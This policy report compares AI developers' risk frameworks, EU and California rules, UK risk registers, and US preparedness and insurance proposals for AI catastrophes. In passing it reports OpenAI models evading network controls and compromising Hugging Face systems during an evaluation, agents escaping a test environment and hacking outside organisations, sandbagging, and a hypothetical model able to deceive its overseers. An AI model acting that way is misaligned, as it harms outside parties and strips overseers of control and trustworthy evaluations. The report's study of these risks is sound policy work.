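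OpenAI has announced changes to its Preparedness Framework but does not appear to have published a third version. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework and would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment.

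Two developments prompted the August announcement. In July, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got around network controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra met the threshold, the first model the company had placed at that level. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release under the existing framework. In April 2025, the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but Astra apparently reached that level first.

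OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, explains how the company protects against harm from training to release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), it divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, when OpenAI can't yet be sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once the public has access, it relies more on the model's own training, automated filters and investigations of suspicious users. The Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them.

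The November page appears to be about controlling models rather than choosing which risks to track. So the April 2025 version, with its five tests and three tracked categories, still seems to be in force in December 2026.

### How company frameworks score on finding risks

In December 2025 the research group SaferAI scored twelve company frameworks, including OpenAI's and Meta's, on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The group gave reasons for each score. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%.

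The criteria for risk identification fall into three groups. Companies should classify the known risks that apply to them, look for unknown risks (for example, through open-ended red-teaming), and model how each risk could lead to harm. Threat modelling belongs to the last group, so its result counts towards the risk identification score. The table gives the median company's score in each area and the "peer ceiling", the score a company would get by matching the best of the twelve companies on every criterion.

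| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Risk identification has the lowest median score of the four areas. A company that copied what its competitors already do would score almost three times the median, but still less than half the available marks. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on predefined categories.

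The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer includes the workstream on "unknown unknowns", and its change log doesn't mention the removal. The Research Categories partly serve the same purpose, but they cover only risks that someone has already named. Meta's workshops are closer to an active search for unknown risks, since their stated purpose includes finding new catastrophic outcomes.

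The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. They also depend on a demanding benchmark from an earlier framework by Siméon Campos, one of the study's co-authors, and his colleagues. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The gap between the median and the peer ceiling is better evidence than the scores, because it compares companies' commitments with those that others in the industry have already made.

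### Objections to the tests

A grave risk can fail the measurability test only because nobody has built a good evaluation for it. For example, a company without access to classified information can't fully test a model's nuclear capabilities. Meta requires a scenario it can simulate so that its decisions rest on evidence and its staff can carry out the framework. OpenAI's system also depends on measurement, because a threshold can't trigger safeguards if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it.

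That justifies treating unmeasured risks differently, but not treating them as smaller. Kaplan and Garrick see scarce data as a reason to state a degree of belief and act on it. OpenAI already does something similar in other cases. If it suspects that a model is sandbagging, it may assume a conservative upper bound on the model's true ability. In August 2026, it also applied stricter controls to Astra when it thought the model might be Critical, several weeks before confirming that it was. It could be equally cautious about a whole category of risk, although a company that did this for every untested risk would have little reason to release anything.

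Persuasion is a harder case because researchers can measure some of it. Goldman and Kahn mention work at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, and OpenAI had defined four levels of persuasive ability in 2023. But the effect of millions of conversations on an election is hard to measure before release. The measurability test requires evaluations that closely track the severe harm, so a good laboratory measure of persuasion might still fail it.

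The "net new" test depends on what counts as an existing tool. OpenAI gives 2021 as an example and does not explain the choice, though it was the last full year before the release of ChatGPT. Comparing every model with the same fixed year makes gradual increases in risk easier to see. Suppose a novice with 2021 tools had a 1% chance of carrying out some attack, and each year's models added one percentage point. The chance would reach 6% by 2026, even though each new model would seem to add little risk compared with the previous year's.

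The disadvantage is that the comparison is a poor measure of the marginal risk of releasing one more model. If free tools already give the novice a 6% chance, a new model that also gives 6% adds nothing, but it still looks dangerous by the standards of 2021. OpenAI deals with this when it sets safeguards, by allowing itself to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

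Critics told Goldman and Kahn that this provision invites a race to the bottom. Stelling and colleagues similarly warn that if companies measure risk relative to competitors, standards could weaken across the industry without any one company making a large change. OpenAI's conditions reduce the danger, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

Meta's 2025 criterion referred to existing tools without giving a year. Taken literally, it meant that an outcome would stop being net new once another developer's model made it possible. Because Meta said it might remove outcomes that no longer met its criteria, it could drop a danger from its list just as that danger became real. Comparing against the tools available in a fixed year avoids this problem.

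The "net new" test is also easier to pass than its name suggests. An old kind of attack counts as net new if AI makes it possible at a new scale, for a new kind of attacker or at a new cost. OpenAI's 2023 framework warned that models could produce persuasive content for almost nothing, so persuasion could qualify. OpenAI therefore probably removed persuasion more because of severity or speed than because it failed this test.

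Slow harms are the least likely to qualify. They pass the last test only if no feasible remedy exists, so it excludes harms that build up gradually and that people could, in principle, put right. A long decline in trust in elections might be one. It could also fail the severity test, because OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, and a corrupted election may cause none that anyone can add up.

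OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that it handles lesser harms through other policies. Meta also describes its framework as one part of a wider system. This division is reasonable because a slow harm gives people time to notice and respond, while an epidemic may not, and because a list that included every social effect of AI would be hard to act on. The weakness is that people may not use a remedy even when one is feasible, and by the time they agree that a slow harm is serious, it may have become irremediable. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, told Goldman and Kahn that downgrading persuasion "ignores context", because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people living under authoritarian governments.

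Because OpenAI requires a risk to pass all five tests, a mistake on any one of them can exclude a risk that deserves tracking. Suppose such a risk has a 90% chance of passing each test, and that the errors are independent. Its chance of passing all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so OpenAI would leave roughly four in ten deserving risks off the list. The true error rates are unknown, and some of the excluded risks would become Research Categories. But Research Categories have no High or Critical thresholds of their own, and OpenAI did not make persuasion a Research Category.

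## Scenario duties in the EU Code of Practice and California law

OpenAI could drop persuasion because it had written its own list of risks. Developers have less choice in the European Union, where the AI Act has since August 2025 required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", whatever their own frameworks cover. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to do this.

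The Code is voluntary. A company can comply with the Act by other means, and signing the Code does not conclusively prove compliance. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under these rules.

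Before signatories put a model on the market, they identify its systemic risks, analyse each one, and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If not, they add safeguards and start again. They report the results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

### Four fixed risks and an open search

Signatories must always assess four risks, which the Code calls "specified".

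| Specified risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Attacks or accidents that a model enables, for example by making weapons accessible to less skilled people |
| Cyber offence | Large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably |
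| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting |

Companies must also search for other risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents and risks concerning public mental health, economic security, concentration of power and non-human welfare. A company lists the risks its model might pose, using outside research, incidents and near misses involving similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific advisers. It then decides which of those risks are systemic.

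The risk must have three essential characteristics. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the drafters describe as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale through the businesses and people who use the model. The Code sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss.

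Companies also weigh six contributing characteristics that make a risk more likely to be systemic: it grows with a model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, develops faster than people can respond, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few actors cause disproportionate harm. Speed and irreversibility only add weight, unlike in OpenAI's tests, so a slow decline in trust in elections could qualify. Being hard to measure doesn't exclude a risk either, and signatories recognise that precaution is important where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment.

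The Code also lists possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies (such as resisting changes to a model's goals) and 13 other factors, including the number of users and the balance between attackers and defenders. Staff can draw on these lists when they search for risks, but the company still decides what the search has found. Most company frameworks do little to look for unknown risks, so the fixed list probably influences what companies assess more than the open search does.

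### From scenarios to a decision

The EU Code of Practice sets out the duty to write scenarios in one sentence. A signatory must develop "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk it has identified, and their number and level of detail must also be "appropriate". The glossary defines the word as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. One company might write a paragraph about a cyberattack and another might write twenty detailed attack paths, and both could argue that they had complied.

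A company's choice of scenarios affects the minimum standard for its testing, because testers must try to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the relevant scenario could. A company whose scenarios involve only novices therefore has a lower minimum than one that includes a skilled criminal group. Scenarios also affect whether a company can claim some exemptions for a new model. The model must be no riskier than an earlier one, and the company must foresee no materially different scenario.

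Analysis has five parts, which may overlap. The company gathers general information about the risk, tests the model, specifies the pathways by which the risk could lead to harm (risk modelling), estimates the probability and severity of that harm, and monitors the model after release. The risk modelling must build on the scenarios.

The methods for modelling and estimation must be at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The definition doesn't specify a method, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus among specialists on what the state of the art is. They compared two leading proposals. One estimates the risk of individual scenarios, and the other sets risk thresholds using a Bayesian network, a map of how the probability of each event depends on others.

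The Code also accepts estimates in words or numbers. Suppose one company rates a cyberattack "unlikely" with "high" impact. Another gives the same attack a 0.5–2% chance of happening in a year and estimates that it would cause €1–10 billion in damage, which makes the expected loss between €5 million and €200 million a year. A regulator couldn't tell from these estimates which company thought the risk was greater.

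This flexibility is defensible because the field is young and a method fixed in 2025 might already be out of date. Companies must keep a record of why they chose a method and give it to the AI Office on request. But until the AI Office says which justifications it accepts, a company can meet the standard with either a brief expert judgement or a full quantitative model.

In the last step, the company decides whether to proceed. It sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. For the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. These tiers work much like capability thresholds. The company must add a safety margin to allow for problems such as weak tests or failing safeguards, and may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models,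 offers sample tiers and scenarios for companies to adapt, and notes that the Code does not require METR's wording.

### Signatories and enforcement

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code of Practice. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. For the first year, the Commission could only talk to companies about compliance. On 2 August 2026 it gained powers to demand information and access to models, require safeguards, order a model's withdrawal, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. It still prefers to start with technical discussions.

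Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include assessing that risk.

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the Euronews story, said the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the requests to the companies covered issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring of use, but she did not mention how companies choose their scenarios.

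Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, because OpenAI's agent had escaped from a test environment. The Code calls for risk assessment during development as well as before release, but it can't extend the Act's scope. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and that formal investigations could open that month.

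### OpenAI's framework for legal compliance

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, partly as the public summary of the framework the Code requires. The document covers the Code's four specified risks, and its descriptions of cyber and weapons risks closely follow the Code's wording. It describes harmful manipulation as covering influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

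Neither the new framework nor OpenAI's announcement of it cites fresh evidence that manipulation has become more dangerous since the company stopped tracking persuasion thirteen months earlier. According to the announcement, the framework applies parts of the company's existing approach to specific legal obligations. OpenAI has to address manipulation there because the Code names it, but manipulation remains off the company's own tracked list under its five tests. A scenario about an AI-run election campaign can therefore fall inside one of the company's frameworks and outside the other.

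OpenAI treats the four risks unevenly. It sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. In the second cyber tier, a model substantially helps small organisations by removing bottlenecks that limit their attacks. In the third, a model can carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. The tiers for loss of control are still exploratory, except those related to AI self-improvement. The two higher weapons tiers describe only biological and chemical threats.

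OpenAI publishes no tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It estimates probability and severity for the other three risks but is still developing a way to assess manipulation.

That is hard to reconcile with the Code, which requires an estimate for every identified risk and measurable tiers for all four specified risks. It allows other criteria only for risks outside those four. The fuller version of the framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more. OpenAI's practical argument also has some merit, because influence campaigns are hard to test for before release. But so far, the public framework has only put manipulation back on a list, without adding a new test for it.

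The framework doesn't include the scenarios either. OpenAI writes that it develops scenarios and threat models, and tests for the specific threats they identify, but the framework shows only the tiers and some examples of what a model at each tier might do. Readers can't tell how many scenarios OpenAI wrote for each risk or which ones it rejected.

### California's narrower list

OpenAI uses the same document to comply with California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The total includes operations used in later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties.

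California's law, in the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer "will materially contribute" to the harm by developing, storing, using or releasing a model. A single incident must leave more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Three related attacks that each seriously injured 40 people would not count if a court treated them as separate incidents. OpenAI's framework mentions more than 50 deaths but not serious injuries, although its definition is not meant to be exhaustive.

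Foreseeability in law usually depends on what a reasonable person in the same position could have anticipated. The test is whether a developer should have thought of a scenario, and it requires no particular probability. A company can't easily call a risk unforeseeable once researchers have published a detailed scenario for it, so work on generating scenarios may widen what developers have to consider. "Material" excludes trivial risks, but the law sets no percentage threshold. The requirement that the model "materially contribute" is similar to asking about uplift, but the definition specifies no baseline year or tool for comparison.

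The harm must also arise in one of three ways, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The model gives expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; it autonomously carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user. The list does not include manipulation or cyberattacks in which people direct the model at each stage.

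| Risk | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | EU Code | SB 53 | OpenAI's governance framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Specified | Listed | Tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Specified | Listed | Included, without specific higher tiers |
| Cyberattacks that people direct | Tracked | Specified | Not listed | Tiers |
| Models evading human control | Research only | Specified | Listed | Tiers, mostly exploratory |
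| Manipulation of public opinion | Not tracked | Specified | Not listed | Included, without tiers |

Only biological and chemical weapons are fully covered in every column. The other differences mostly reflect each list's purpose. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that SB 53 focuses on catastrophes rather than bias, misinformation or privacy. The EU's rules also cover fundamental rights, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions alongside the four specified risks.

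SB 53 has no equivalent of the Code's duty to write scenarios. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and keep it up to date, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken under the framework. The Code asks for much more detailed reports, but these go to the AI Office. Companies only have to publish summaries of them, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

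Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models (Mayer Brown, 2025). The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

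## How governments choose a worst case to plan for

A national government has to weigh AI misuse against floods, epidemics and power cuts, whereas a developer can limit its planning to harms from its own models. The government then has to tell hospitals, police and local councils what to be ready for. The United Kingdom publishes more of this process than most countries. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), issued on 14 July, is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It covers 95 risks. The 2025 edition covered 89, according to *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025) by BCI, a professional body for continuity planners.

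### The reasonable worst case

A risk could turn out in many ways, and officials usually plan for one of them, the *reasonable worst-case scenario*. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines it as the worst plausible version of a risk, leaving out "highly unlikely extremes". Guidance to officials, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), required the scenario to be "challenging yet plausible". In the current scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, up to half the population falls ill.

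A health department can't stockpile for "a pandemic" in general, so it needs a specific figure. Leaving out the extremes keeps the cost of preparing in proportion. But the choice of scenario also affects how serious the risk looks, because the likelihood score doesn't cover every possible pandemic or attack. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* explains that the score is the chance of the chosen scenario occurring at least once in the period.

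Suppose an attack could take one of three mutually exclusive forms, with these invented figures.

| Version | Chance in two years | Deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 4% | 50 | 2 |
| Severe | 1.5% | 500 | 7.5 |
| Extreme | 0.05% | 50,000 | 25 |

If officials leave out the extreme version as highly unlikely, they plan for 500 deaths at a likelihood of 1.5%. That version accounts for almost three-quarters of the expected deaths, but neither score reflects this. The guide sets no probability threshold for "highly unlikely", so the scenario's writers must use their own judgement.

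### From a department's proposal to the matrix

Officials look for risks by consulting specialists in government, the devolved administrations, universities and industry. The owner of each risk, usually a department, then writes and scores the scenario, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. The guidance released by the Covid inquiry appears to allow a risk to be left out if its description is too specific to assess or if there is too little evidence. The evidence requirement resembles OpenAI's measurability test and has the same weakness.

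Panels from industry, charities, universities and local and national government review the results, partly to prevent groupthink. Officials then place each risk on a matrix with two five-point scales.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

The impact score covers seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The most severe consequences drive the score, so a risk that does terrible damage in one category isn't rated as mild just because it does little in the others.

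Officials assess how likely accidents and natural hazards are over five years, but they assess malicious acts over only two because threats from people can change faster. This makes the scores hard to compare. An event with a 2% chance each year has a 9.6% chance of happening at least once in five years and a 4% chance in two, so it would score 4 as an accident but 3 as an attack.

The impact labels in the UK's National Risk Register also differ from those in AI policy. In the examples given by Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, "moderate" covers up to 200 deaths. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for "catastrophic" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so an attack that killed 100 people could be moderate in the British register but catastrophic under the California law.

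### Where AI appears

The register deals with *acute* risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response. The government treats AI itself as a *chronic* risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. An earlier edition listed AI among the chronic risks but did not assess it. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* described this omission as a shame, given how serious the chronic risks were.

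The UK Government's July 2025 *Chronic Risks Analysis* describes 26 risks without giving them probabilities, because officials judged that such scores work less well for lasting problems that affect whole systems. Officials reviewed published evidence, held workshops about possible futures, and mapped how chronic and acute risks might affect each other. They linked AI to the acute risks of cyberattack and of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, noting that advanced AI might be used to design bioweapons. They also expected that easier access to AI, particularly open-source models, could help less sophisticated attackers.

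The 2026 National Risk Register added seven risks. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) linked the new cyberattack entries to the rapid spread and growing sophistication of AI.

| Concern | How the government handles it |
|---|---|
| AI in general | Chronic risk, with no scores |
| Cyberattacks on data centres, water systems and police systems | New acute risks in 2026, each with a 5–25% likelihood and moderate impact |
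| Interference in democratic processes | New acute risk in 2026 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | Acute risks that AI might worsen |
| Loss of control over AI | A separate AI risk register kept by the science and technology department |

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, and a year later the British government added election interference to its national risk register. The two decisions are compatible because the register covers interference by any means, including hacked documents and threats against candidates.

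Those responsible for an acute risk must show how chronic risks such as AI make it worse. This puts AI into scenarios that emergency planners already understand, and they can prepare for a failed water supply without knowing who or what caused it. But each published score combines the baseline risk with whatever AI adds, so the register doesn't show AI's uplift or marginal risk. For example, a reader can't tell whether AI raised the likelihood of an attack on a water company from 6% to 7% or to 20%, because both results fall in the same band.

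Loss of control fits the chronic category least well. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer from February, Jarvis (2026) told an MP who wanted loss-of-control scenarios in the next register that the department's own AI register already included them. None of the additions the government has described for July is such a scenario. One reason may be that nobody knows how to score the risk. The House of Lords Library notes that experts have found theoretical pathways to loss of control, but that its likelihood and impact are uncertain.

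In September, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) about actual incidents, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. In October, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that officials were considering how to have near misses reported and working out how to respond to serious incidents involving agents, which could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for. A sudden, serious incident involving agents meets the government's definition of an acute risk, so there is a good case for giving it an entry, even if its likelihood can only be given as a wide range.

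### Criticisms of the method

In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the House of Lords committee on risk assessment and risk planning criticised the process's two-year horizon at the time as too short. It also said that officials paid too little attention to rare but very damaging events and to failures that spread from one system to another. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the method for the Cabinet Office, raised similar concerns in *Building Resilience* (2023) and recommended examining several scenarios for each risk instead of one.

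Before Covid-19, British planners had prepared mainly for pandemic influenza, and in 2024 the public inquiry into the pandemic recommended that the government move away from relying on single worst cases. Planning for several scenarios costs more and can leave departments without a clear target, but it shows which preparations would be useful in most of those scenarios.

The UK government accepted part of this criticism. It lengthened the horizon for accidents and natural hazards to five years, as in the 2015 edition of its *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*. It gave chronic risks their own analysis, brought in more outside experts, and in 2025 began updating risks whenever new evidence appeared instead of all at once. But it kept the system in which a lead department plans for each risk, which the inquiry had wanted to abolish for emergencies affecting the whole country. It argued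 that departments have the expertise and contacts, and promised a stronger role for the Cabinet Office.

The register is still based on the reasonable worst case. The 2026 edition has eight "linked scenarios", but they appear to be variants of a single risk, such as tidal, river and surface-water flooding, rather than chains in which one emergency sets off another. Officials do consider some knock-on effects within a scenario, such as the loss of water, fuel and communications in a national power outage.

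Linked events matter for AI misuse because one new tool could make many targets easier to attack. Suppose attacks on data centres, water systems and police systems each have a 10% chance of happening in a given period. If they are independent, the chance of all three happening in that period is 0.1%. If all three depend on whether attackers obtain the same AI system, the chance could be as high as 10%. A risk matrix that lists the three attacks separately would show the same entries in both cases.

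A longer horizon is harder to recommend for AI. Narayan cited tests in which the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow about 28-fold in two years, so even a two-year estimate of likelihood has to account for attackers with very different tools. A longer horizon would give departments more time to build defences but make their estimates less reliable. Frequent updates help, provided officials revise the scenario as well as its score.

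### Three hypothetical emergencies in the United States

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined whether the US federal government could detect and respond to an AI emergency. They used three scenarios without scoring them: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, and users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each threat they described a plausible situation, listed ways the government could detect it and respond, and looked for gaps.

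In the loss-of-control scenario, a company's new model speeds up AI research tenfold. Safety tests suggest the model may soon be able to deceive its overseers, but the company keeps using the model internally because it fears a less careful competitor will overtake it. Some employees worry about national security but don't know whom in government to tell. Officials are focused on misuse and competition with China.

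Wasil and colleagues made ten recommendations to address such gaps, including regular interviews with staff at AI companies, a hotline answered by people who can recognise an AI emergency, government auditors inside the companies, response plans with agreed triggers, and drills. They also noted that the National Preparedness Report, a federal review of readiness for emergencies, did not mention AI risk.

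This method works without probabilities because its findings are conditional. For example, anyone can check whether someone in government would take the call if an employee discovered a dangerous model tomorrow, and the answer is the same whether the chance of that emergency is 10% or 0.1%. A remedy that helps in all three scenarios, such as the hotline, is also a safer choice than one that helps in only one.

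The method can't show how much to spend. Wasil and colleagues argue that a plausible threat is worth taking seriously, but many other plausible threats compete for the same money. A hotline is cheap enough to justify even if the threat is unlikely. Placing auditors in every leading company costs more, and officials need at least a rough idea of how likely the threats are to compare it with, say, better disease surveillance. A scenario's writers also decide what goes wrong in it. The employee who doesn't know whom to call, for example, is their assumption, and someone has to check the actual reporting channels to find out whether that gap exists. Exercises with real officials can expose gaps that the writers didn't include.

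Federal arrangements have changed since 2024. In October 2026, President Trump chose the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead an AI task force, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Names Intelligence Chief Clayton as AI Czar, to Head Task Force* (2026). The following month, the task force recommended easing liability to encourage disclosure about AI, according to Eastland's *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (2026). This recommendation is a different answer to the detection problem that Wasil and colleagues had identified.

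### Asking insurers what a disaster would cost

Scenarios and lists of gaps don't show how large the loss would be. In August 2026, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his co-authors, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, proposed a way to estimate it in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*. They want the US government to give insurers prescribed AI catastrophes and ask what each would cost, as it already does with terrorist attacks.

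Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made terrorism very hard to insure. Private insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the federal government pays most of the losses above a certain level. Since 2016 the Treasury has collected data from insurers each year in a "data call", mandatory for all but the smallest since 2017. One part describes an imaginary attack, down to its map coordinates. In the 2026 version, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and disrupt a large cloud provider at about the same time.

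Each insurer estimates its total losses and how much of them it and the government would each pay. A contractor combines the answers and removes the companies' names. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants produced losses of more than $240 billion. The programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year, and Carpenter and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 700 insurers took part in 2017.

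An AI version of the exercise would show which scenarios cost most, which industries would bear the losses, whether one event would trigger claims on thousands of policies at once, and how much the government might have to pay. Insurers have the staff and the property and policy records to make these estimates, which most scenario writers lack. Repeating the exercise each year would improve insurers' methods.

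The data call covers only the size of the loss if the disaster happens, so the answer would not show how likely the disaster is. Insurers normally use both the probability and the size of a loss to set a premium. For a $100 billion disaster, the expected loss is $100 million a year if the annual chance is 1 in 1,000 and $1 million if it is 1 in 100,000, but the answer to the data call is $100 billion in both cases.

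Carpenter had included probabilities in an earlier proposal. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, suggested that one team write detailed catastrophes and a separate team of underwriters estimate both the likelihood and the damage. They begin with a standard insurance model, in which total losses up to time *t* are

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes by time *t* and each Z is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes arrive at an average rate *r* and their size doesn't depend on how often they occur, the expected total loss is *r* × *t* × the average loss per catastrophe. A data call like the Treasury's helps to estimate the losses but not *r*.

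This weakens one of the arguments for the August proposal. Carpenter and his co-authors expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. Underwriters could do that if someone asked them for probabilities. If they estimate only losses, a nearly impossible disaster can produce the largest figure and attract the most attention.

The figure also would not isolate AI's contribution, because a cloud outage costs about the same whether or not AI helped cause it. The August essay treats this as an advantage, since insurers can reuse what they know from similar disasters without AI. They can do that when estimating damage, but AI's main effect may be to make such attacks more frequent or open to more people, and the estimate leaves that out.

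Insured losses also omit much of the cost to governments, uninsured people and other countries, and a damaged election produces few claims. The gap between insured losses and total harm could widen for AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers pulling back from AI risks, and EconoFact reports that they lack reliable data for predicting large AI losses. If most policies excluded AI, insurers could truthfully report small losses from an enormous disaster. An AI data call would therefore have to cover total economic damage and casualties as well as claims.

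The terrorism programme also depends on Congress, which had still not reauthorised it by September 2026, according to *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* (Hemenway, 2026). An AI version could begin without a federal promise to share losses, because insurers can estimate the cost of a disaster they don't cover. But they would have less reason to estimate it accurately than if their own money depended on it.

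## A survey of 272 experts that ranks 24 AI risks

In late 2025, a team from MIT and the University of Queensland ran a Delphi survey asking specialists about both the likelihood and the severity of 24 kinds of AI risk. Saeri and colleagues published the results in June 2026. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate what a prescribed disaster would cost without estimating how likely it is.

### Who took part

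The panel had 272 members from 37 countries. Each member needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI governance and risk. Of the 227 who described their employer, 156 worked at universities or other research organisations, 12 in government and 9 at companies developing the most advanced AI.

The team found experts in four ways. It invited people from a database compiled from conferences, publications and referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, let people nominate themselves on a public form, and used its professional networks. Of the 826 people invited through the first two routes, 163 (20%) completed the survey, which suggests that about 40% of the 272 experts came through the other two.

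In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and, if they wished, their reasons. In October and November they saw charts of the group's answers, anonymous comments and summaries, and could revise their ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about. Just 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, 120 in dangerous capabilities and 163 in AI's lack of transparency. Everyone could also choose up to three greatest concerns from the full list.

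### One scale for 24 risks

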